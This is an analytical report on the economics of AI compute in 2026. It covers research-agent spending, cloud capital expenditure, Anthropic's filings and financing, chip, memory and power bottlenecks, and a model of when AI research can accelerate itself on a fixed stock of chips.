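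OpenAI also reported that internal use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown only about 22-fold over the same period. It did not explain the difference, but newer models may use more compute per token, and the token count may include teams outside research. OpenAI cautioned that neither number measures research progress.

By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing a median close to zero in February and about $150 in June. Much of the growth since the start of the year therefore reflects how little researchers used agents before.

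These figures give a rough estimate of the agents' share of research compute. If the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940. Over 250 working days, that comes to $235 million for every thousand researchers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, the agents of a thousand researchers would account for about 1 per cent of research compute spending. The true average could be well above $940, but these are customer prices, which include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own cost is lower.

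At the recent pace, coding agents' share of OpenAI's research budget would grow from 1 per cent to 8 per cent in about three months if the budget stayed the same. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at customer prices. By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Cunningham and colleagues count how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and research inference among the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI development can accelerate itself. A published figure for the agents' share of the budget would help more than another growth rate.

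### The choice each month

OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, and new datacentres take time to build. In any month, a developer in this position has a nearly fixed number of chips to divide between serving customers, running experiments, running research agents and training the next model. It may not be able to reassign the chips that cloud partners use to sell its models.

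Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, while training a new model ties up a large block of chips and brings in nothing until the run is finished. A developer that runs short of chips must slow its service or limit how much people use it. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, when OpenAI had very roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips, or between a fifth and a half of the company's total. A final training run can therefore use a small share of a year's compute but still displace much other work while it lasts.

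Experiments help only if an idea works and reaches a later model, whereas agents can save researchers' time immediately. But agents need chips for their own reasoning and for the experiments they start. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, as its researchers used agents more, although the company also had more compute than before. If a lack of compute for experiments limits progress, running more agents could make that shortage worse.

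Chips can move quickly between research projects. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research systems, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. The number working on other models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

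In principle, a developer should move chips between customers and research until an extra chip would be worth the same in either. An hour of chip time sold to a customer has a known price, but the value of an hour spent on an experiment depends on whether the idea works and what a future model will earn. Managers therefore have to rely largely on judgement.

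## Why developers and investors expect the spending to pay

A developer has a nearly fixed stock of chips to share out in any given month, but it can order more for later years, and those orders have become very large. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the datacentre construction. They use some of their datacentres themselves and rent out the rest. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The table shows what they expected to spend in all of 2026.

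| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September. That leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as they spent in the third. Fitzgerald describes early guidance for 2027, which is still qualitative. Some of the money is not for AI, since Amazon's total includes spending on warehouses.

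The developers' revenue is much smaller but has grown faster. Anthropic first published detailed accounts in autumn 2026, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's November filing, and the first-quarter figures can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
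|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | loss of $0.6 billion |

Four quarters at the latest level would bring in $68 billion. The third-quarter loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, but *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that most of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities. The notes rose in value on paper because investors valued the company more highly.

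OpenAI publishes less. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, it reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to hold its own share offering in 2027, which may require it to disclose more.

### Demand that exceeds supply

The simplest reason to build is that demand exceeds what developers can serve. Anthropic's filing reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million.

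Anthropic's spending on compute also suggests strong demand. In the third quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. That is about half of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. Anthropic would have no reason to pay this premium if it had idle chips. However, some of the extra compute may have gone to training, so the purchase is stronger evidence of a chip shortage than of customer demand.

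Cloud companies report shortages too. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news service 钛媒体, describes customers queuing for capacity at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, with orders reaching into 2028. In October, Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Keeping up with rivals

A developer also needs compute to train models that customers will prefer to its competitors'. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that weaker models can quickly slow revenue growth. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models comparing poorly with its rivals' for a time. Users had disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra had impressed them.

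This covers only one quarter, and Mowshowitz also mentions two other explanations: customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model, and a possible seasonal dip in use. Still, the account fits the earlier finding that demand for a model rises with its capability.

Each developer may have a good reason to keep spending even when the industry as a whole would earn more by spending less. A developer risks losing customers if it cuts its training budget and its rivals do not, though matching their spending may not win it any new ones. Competition can therefore explain a great deal of datacentre construction, but it is not evidence that the construction will be profitable.

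### Reserving capacity early

Because short-term compute costs much more, a developer that expects to grow will try to reserve capacity years ahead. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, up nearly $7 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment.

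Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments equals about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rijo says the commitments run over the next two decades. Equal instalments over that time would come to $45 billion a year, which Anthropic's present revenue could cover. But many contracts are shorter. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, written before the latest filings, lists a SpaceX agreement worth up to $45 billion that ends in May 2029, and one for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips that runs from 2027 to 2031. If half of the total fell due within five years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year in that period, a third more than its present revenue.

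Early contracts are therefore a bet that demand will keep rising. If it does, Anthropic will have cheaper compute than a rival that waited. If it doesn't, Anthropic will owe money for chips it does not need, when other developers probably have spare chips too.

### Automating AI research

Developers also say they want AI systems to take over AI research. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company makes this its core business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The phrase comes from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

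This statement describes an expectation, and it appears among the risk factors, where a company has legal reasons to mention anything that might happen. A company about to sell shares also benefits if investors believe that its research will soon speed up, although it is legally liable for misleading them.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had internal goals of having an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. Even 200,000 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs would need about half a gigawatt of power, so the plan requires large datacentres.

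In 2025 Google DeepMind reported results, rather than targets, for AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests algorithms. One of its methods for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and another improvement cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they fall far short of automating a researcher.

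The records of actual use are less dramatic than the plans. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude writes 90 per cent of its own code. But writing code is only part of research, and the figure does not measure how much faster the research goes. By the rough estimate in the previous section, agents accounted for about 1 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in August 2026.

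Automated research therefore explains little of the compute that developers use today. It may explain more of what they have ordered for the 2030s, since a developer that expects AI systems to do useful research will want chips to run them on. But a developer that expects only more customers could order the same chips, so the contracts don't show which motive mattered more.

### The economics of one gigawatt

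Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt can be used to work out roughly what a datacentre must earn. Suppose $28 billion of this buys chips and other computing hardware, and $10 billion buys the building, cooling and power equipment, which last 20 years. Suppose also that the chips draw 70 per cent of their maximum power on average, cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent, and electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour. The electricity bill is then about $0.6 billion a year.

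The rest of the yearly cost depends on how long the chips remain useful and on the owner's cost of capital. The table shows the cost of electricity plus the equal yearly payment that would repay the whole investment with interest. It leaves out staff, repairs and taxes.

| Useful life of the chips | Yearly cost at 5% interest | Yearly cost at 9% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.6 billion | $12.7 billion |
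| 4 years | $9.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 5 years | $7.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 6 years | $6.9 billion | $7.9 billion |

Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. At five years and 9 per cent, the chips account for $7.2 billion of the $8.9 billion and electricity for only $0.6 billion, so an owner would gain far more from keeping its chips in use for an extra year than from finding cheaper power. Chips usually still work after five years, but may not be worth running if newer ones do much more computation with the same scarce electricity.

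An owner that rents out its chips can compare this cost with market prices. OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If customers rent them 70 per cent of the time, the owner needs about $1.17 per H100-equivalent for each hour rented. The rents of $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI used in its estimates for 2024 and 2025 would comfortably cover that. If the chips last only three years, the owner needs $1.68, and a rent of $1.50 would not cover the cost.

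Developers must earn more, because they also pay for staff and data, and the chips they use for research earn no direct revenue. In 2025, OpenAI had annualised revenue of $20 billion and 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. This is a little above the $8.9 billion in the table, but would not cover the cost of chips that lasted only three years.

The comparison looks better for Anthropic, though it requires another assumption. The company had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. If that capacity has grown fourfold a year, in line with its spending on compute, it reached about 4 gigawatts by the end of September 2026. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would then be about $17 billion a year per gigawatt, against compute spending of about $10 billion. This spending is close to the calculated cost, which suggests the calculation is at least roughly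 right. Anthropic still made an operating loss because it had other costs and paid a premium for half of its compute.

### How companies finance the building

For years the large cloud companies could pay for datacentres from the profits of their existing businesses, but this has become harder. The cloud companies whose accounts 钛媒体 examined had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on new assets than their operations brought in. Companies can fill this gap by selling bonds, and the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of them in 2026, according to a Reuters report on the Bank of England's November warning about AI finance. That is about two fifths of the year's forecast capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, although the companies issuing the bonds may not be exactly these four.

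Leases let a developer use a datacentre without buying it. Another company builds the site, often with borrowed money, and the developer promises to pay rent for years. Lenders lend because of that promise, so their loans are only as safe as the developer's future revenue. A lease that has not yet begun does not appear as a debt on the developer's balance sheet. LeMagIT names Anthropic's very large off-balance-sheet commitments as a risk to the company's stability.

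Selling shares brings in money that a company does not have to repay. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $91.6 billion for itself by selling shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The seven companies' shares have no voting rights, and Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, filed on 17 November, describes the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners". Most of the seven make chips or memory or rent out computers, so they stand to gain when Anthropic expands.

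Suppliers lend to AI developers as well as investing in them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom, which helps to make Google's TPUs, finances the rent on Anthropic's chips through notes worth $42 billion. The 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

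Critics call arrangements like these circular because money can return to the company that provided it. For example, Google buys Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic has promised to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Google then records revenue that its own investment helped to pay for. The revenue supports Google's share price, and Anthropic's growth raises the value of Google's stake. Google also sells a model that competes with Anthropic's.

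None of this is improper in itself, and manufacturers in other industries also lend to their customers. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a supplier's sales growth would exist without its own money. A failure would also hurt the same companies in several ways. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would lose both a customer and the value of its Anthropic shares.

Only 22 per cent of the money that Anthropic received in its November offering was circular funding from the seven companies. Public investors supplied the rest. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so the offering brought its total to roughly $250 billion, a little over a quarter of its commitments. It will have to cover the remainder with future revenue or money from new investors.

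### The case for a bubble and the reply

People who call the spending a bubble argue that share prices and construction both depend on profits that will not arrive in time. If the four companies put all of the roughly $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026 into datacentres like the one-gigawatt example, those datacentres would have to earn about $170 billion a year for five years to cover their costs. Each further year of spending at that level would add another $170 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's was above $20 billion when it last published a figure.

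The comparison understates the return on the spending in one respect, because many of the chips serve advertising, search and thousands of other cloud customers. But adding the cloud companies' own AI revenue would overstate it, because part of that revenue comes from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance the spending, what it would return, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

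The Bank of England is concerned about what would happen to lenders if AI earned less than expected. In its Financial Stability Report of late November, it called AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one company more likely to spread to others. It also judged that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, even after the fall. The Bank did not predict that AI would fail to earn the money.

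Anthropic's own offering shows both investors' caution and their optimism. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that the company set its first price range during the sell-off, well below the $2 trillion valuation that some had suggested a few weeks earlier. Eight days later, it sold the shares above that range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That is about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing quickly.

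The main reply to the bubble argument is that developers and cloud companies can sell all the capacity they have, whereas builders in a typical property bubble finish offices that nobody rents. Customers are waiting for capacity, and Anthropic pays extra to get chips sooner. A buyer who only wanted to profit from rising share prices would have no use for a few months of computer time.

This is strong evidence of demand today, but the long order books are weaker evidence of future demand than they seem. Orders that reach into 2028 include promises from developers such as Anthropic, which must earn or raise the money first. Spending by the developers' own customers is a better test, because a business that pays for Claude usually has no stake in a chip maker. That spending has risen very fast, but it could fall quickly. LeMagIT lists the volatility of Anthropic's large customers as one of the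 company's main risks, and few of them are likely to have signed contracts as long as Anthropic's own.

Whether those customers keep paying depends on what they gain from AI, and the wider economy shows only limited evidence of gains so far. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that datacentre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small for such a large investment because most of the money pays for imported equipment. The estimate rises to about 0.6 per cent when it includes extra spending by people whose shares had risen, so roughly half of the gain depends on the stock market. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

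## Chips, electricity and construction as limits on growth

A developer with the money for a new datacentre still has to wait for factories, power companies and builders. Existing factories need about half a year to make the chips, and a site of one gigawatt takes about two years to build. If a chip manufacturer has to build a new factory first, the wait can be three to five years. In late 2026 the main bottleneck is probably production of the most advanced chips, followed closely by memory, although some sites have chips but no electricity.

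### From an order to a working datacentre

An AI chip combines parts from several suppliers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the logic, which does the arithmetic, on silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the logic. TSMC then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

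The table gives approximate times for each stage. Some stages can overlap, since a developer can put up a building while TSMC makes the chips.

| Stage | With existing capacity | If the supplier must expand first |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 14–20 weeks | 3–5 years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | more than 6 months | shortage expected through 2027 |
| Packaging and testing | about 6 weeks | 8 months for new machines, plus installation |
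| Grid connection | varies by site | up to 7 years |
| Construction of a one-gigawatt site | about 2 years | – |
| Fitting out a finished building (part of construction) | about 5 months | – |

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, published the production times for logic and packaging during the 2021 chip shortage. The memory figure comes from TrendForce, a market research company. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and each layer can be added only after the one below it is finished.

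In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to begin mass production, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC has finished the building for its second factory in Arizona, but it is still installing the machines and expects mass production only in the third quarter of 2027. It can move faster at a site it already runs. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei announced an extra factory in Tainan that should start mass production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. According to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC is also converting older production lines but still expected supply to stay tight for about three years.

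Packaging lines are quicker to add. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait for new packaging machines at eight months. TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives two years as the time needed to build a one-gigawatt site. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Developers start using finished buildings before the whole site is complete. OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to reach a million in November 2026 as more buildings opened.

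### The tightest stage

The main shortage has moved from one component to another. Epoch AI found that packaging limited chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory then became the bottleneck, because new chips need much more of it. NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, and all three memory suppliers had effectively sold out.

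The four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Logic was easier to get because they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs for it. Outbidding them is becoming harder as NVIDIA's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI takes up more of the most advanced capacity.

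TSMC regards the supply of its own wafers as the main constraint. In January 2026 its managers said that the large cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier, so wafers were now the bottleneck, according to StatementDog's summary and transcript of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has since sent a team to the United States to check this by looking at power supplies and datacentre construction. In October it reported that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for power and its customers' finances, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). TSMC's C.C. Wei was less definite on the same day, telling analysts that he could not judge whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported.

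TSMC has an interest in describing its chips as scarce, but it would also bear much of the cost of building too many factories. Its customers report the same shortage. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* described Broadcom as short of wafers, optical parts, circuit boards and packaging. Broadcom's need for more wafers suggests that memory is not much scarcer than logic chips, because otherwise it would have little use for the extra wafers.

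It is still uncertain which shortage limits growth most. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Wei called packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both packaging and advanced logic. A chip needs all of these parts, so when one shortage eases, another will soon limit production.

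### How fast compute is growing

Despite the shortages, compute is growing quickly by every measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the figures for chips and agents, and its *AI data centers* gives the figures for the largest site.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Compute of all AI chips sold to date | about 9 months | 2.6-fold |
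| Capacity to run AI agents | about 5.5 months | 4.6-fold |
| Largest datacentre, by power | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Largest datacentre, by compute | 7 months | 3.3-fold |

Compute at the largest site grows faster than power because new chips do more work per watt. Judging from the two growth rates, compute per watt at the largest sites has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Compute can also grow faster than the number of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 800,000 chips, but their total compute doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

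The computing power of the largest site can also grow faster than the world total, because a company can put more of its chips in one place, but this may not last. The largest site, Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one before then, the record will have doubled about every 11 months over that period, instead of every seven.

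Capacity to run agents has grown fastest because agents depend heavily on the speed and size of chips' memory, as well as on arithmetic. An agent working on a large program may have to keep more than 100,000 tokens of code and notes in context, and for each new token it writes, the chips read stored data about all the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA's newest chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second when each request has 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million when it has 128,000.

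Recent chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in arithmetic. The index behind the 4.6-fold figure includes all three, while the other measures of compute include only arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. In May, it used a simpler model that left out the links between chips and estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold, though that estimate is very rough.

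Chip sales are growing more slowly than they used to. The total compute of chips sold rose about sixfold in 2023, when NVIDIA's H100 was new. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips begin.

Sustaining even 2.5-fold growth will be difficult. TSMC's total capacity has grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, so most of the growth in compute must come from better chips and from AI's rising share of production. AI accounted for 12 per cent of advanced logic production in 2025, so its share can grow at most about eightfold. If chips did not improve and total production stayed the same, 2.5-fold annual growth would reach that limit in a little over two years.

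Frontier training runs have grown faster still, about fivefold a year on average since 2020. Once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, that pace can continue only if the total supply grows faster. Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic economic changes, since yearly capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

### Electricity

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips it tracks needed more than 10 gigawatts of power early in 2026, not counting the rest of the servers or the buildings. Total demand from AI is now in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted 23 gigawatts of datacentre capacity under construction at the end of September 2025, about 16 of them in the United States, though this includes datacentres not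 meant for AI.

A large site may wait years for a grid connection, because the power company has to check that its network can carry the load and often has to build new lines and substations. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of datacentres in northern Virginia, warned that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company risked having chips in storage that it could not plug in. Nadella and TSMC can both be right, because the supply of wafers limits how many chips the world produces, while the supply of electricity limits where and how soon their owners can use them.

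Developers avoid the wait mainly by generating their own power. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) brought in gas turbines on trailers and began computing before the grid could supply the whole site. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but developers can easily afford it. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt datacentre, tripling the price of electricity would add $1.2 billion a year, whereas leaving the chips idle for a year would waste $7.2 billion.

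Developers also have to wait for turbines. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had orders and reservations that reached into 2029. Some developers use smaller engines, fuel cells or batteries instead, and others take over sites that already have a strong grid connection. Anthropic, for example, uses a datacentre at Lake Mariner in New York State, on the grounds of a closed coal power station where the previous tenants mined bitcoin. Epoch AI expected the datacentre's capacity to grow from 20,000 H100-equivalents to 270,000 in the year to October 2026.

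A developer may also get a connection sooner by promising to use less power when the grid is under strain. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times. Such cuts disrupt training little, because a training run can pause and resume later. A site that serves customers can't cut back as easily unless another site can take over its work.

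Contracts with wind and solar farms are less useful for getting power quickly. Arnold found that the largest datacentre operators signed about half of all corporate contracts for clean power in 2025. These contracts pay for new generation, but a datacentre still needs a grid connection.

### Local opposition

Residents object to datacentres because of noise, water use, lost farmland and fear of higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, found that over about two years to March 2025, local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. It counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

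Heatmap, an energy news service, counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. If they had all been AI datacentres, they would have cost roughly $120 billion to $150 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, including the chips.

That is a lot of capacity compared with the 16 gigawatts under construction in the United States, but it overstates the loss of compute. A developer can often move a cancelled project to another town and install the chips there or elsewhere. As long as chips remain the scarcer input, a cancellation mostly changes where the compute goes. Cancellations would matter more if many states restricted construction at once, or if replacement sites had to start at the back of the queue for power.

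### Which delays more intelligence could shorten

AI can probably save the most time in planning and engineering. Power companies run simulations before they approve a connection, and in 2025 Google and PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced a project to speed up that work with AI. AI could also help chip manufacturers find the causes of defects sooner and so get more working chips from each wafer. AI-assisted chip design may raise the compute per wafer too, although factories still have to manufacture the new designs.

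Physical work is harder to speed up. Better scheduling can remove the idle time between steps, but concrete still has to set and machines still have to arrive. An AI system can write a permit application in an hour, but that doesn't make residents more willing to accept the datacentre, and approval still depends on public hearings, elections and courts.

Other delays come from suppliers' reluctance to invest. A memory manufacturer that expands too far is left with expensive factories when demand falls, so it may prefer a shortage to the risk of a glut. Customers can reduce that risk by paying for the expansion, and large ones have reportedly offered to fund SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines to equip them. TSMC is also expanding, with nearly 25 construction projects under way and $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending planned for 2026. But it says chipmaking equipment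 is in short supply, so faster expansion depends on its suppliers expanding too.

A better chip design that fits existing factories could reach datacentres in about a year, with half a year for production and up to five months for installation. This assumes that TSMC gives the new chip capacity that another chip would have used. A loop that needs more factories is much slower, because a new factory takes three to five years, according to Wei. In that time, models would gain 42 to 70 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace of 14 points a year, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

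Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the growth of compute, which better algorithms have depended on in the past. By Wei's figures, a new TSMC site would begin mass production between late 2029 and late 2031, even if the company decided to build it today. Until then, any extra compute from the hardware loop has to come mainly from existing sites, factories already under construction and better use of each wafer.

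## When AI research can accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips

The software loop needs no new factories, and developers already use AI to search for better algorithms. It is unclear whether each round of improvement brings the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to three quantities that a developer could in principle measure. With the values they chose, the loop is not yet strong enough to keep AI progress speeding up. But this result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and estimates of that growth vary widely.

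### Ideas that get harder to find

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of a technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and let L be the number of researchers. In the model, the yearly growth rate of A equals

δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponents λ and β are elasticities. If the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent, growth rises by λ per cent. Economists usually take λ to be one or less, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If A rises by 1 per cent while the number of researchers stays the same, growth falls by β per cent, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

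With a fixed staff, progress therefore slows. It stays steady only if the staff grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L equals λ/β. This ratio, called the return to research, is roughly the number of times the technology doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. With a return of 0.5, researchers must double their cumulative effort twice to double efficiency once.

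An economist can estimate the ratio from two growth rates without knowing λ or β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that, across the whole US economy between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research inputs by 5.15 per cent, which gives a return of about 0.27. For Stockfish, a chess program whose developers have recorded its progress in detail, the paper reports a return of about 0.83.

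Such estimates assume that the research caused the progress. In the US data, research and progress rise together so closely that Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that extra research had no effect. Few economists believe it had none, but two series that both rise smoothly give little evidence about whether one causes the other.

### Adding AI to the research staff

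Jones's researchers come from outside the model. Cunningham and colleagues replace them with total research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and experiments, and they let it depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the number of chips and people stays fixed. The effects are as follows:

1. Capability rises by c per cent, where c is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.
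2. Research effort rises by e per cent for each 1 per cent of capability, or e × c per cent in all.
3. The extra effort raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ × e × c per cent.
4. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent.

Growth speeds up if the gain in step 3 is larger than the loss in step 4. Dividing both by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

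(λ/β) × e × c > 1

AI research can accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips only if the product of three quantities exceeds one: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is below one, AI still makes research faster than it would be without AI, but growth slows over time unless the developer adds chips or people.

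### Today's loop in numbers

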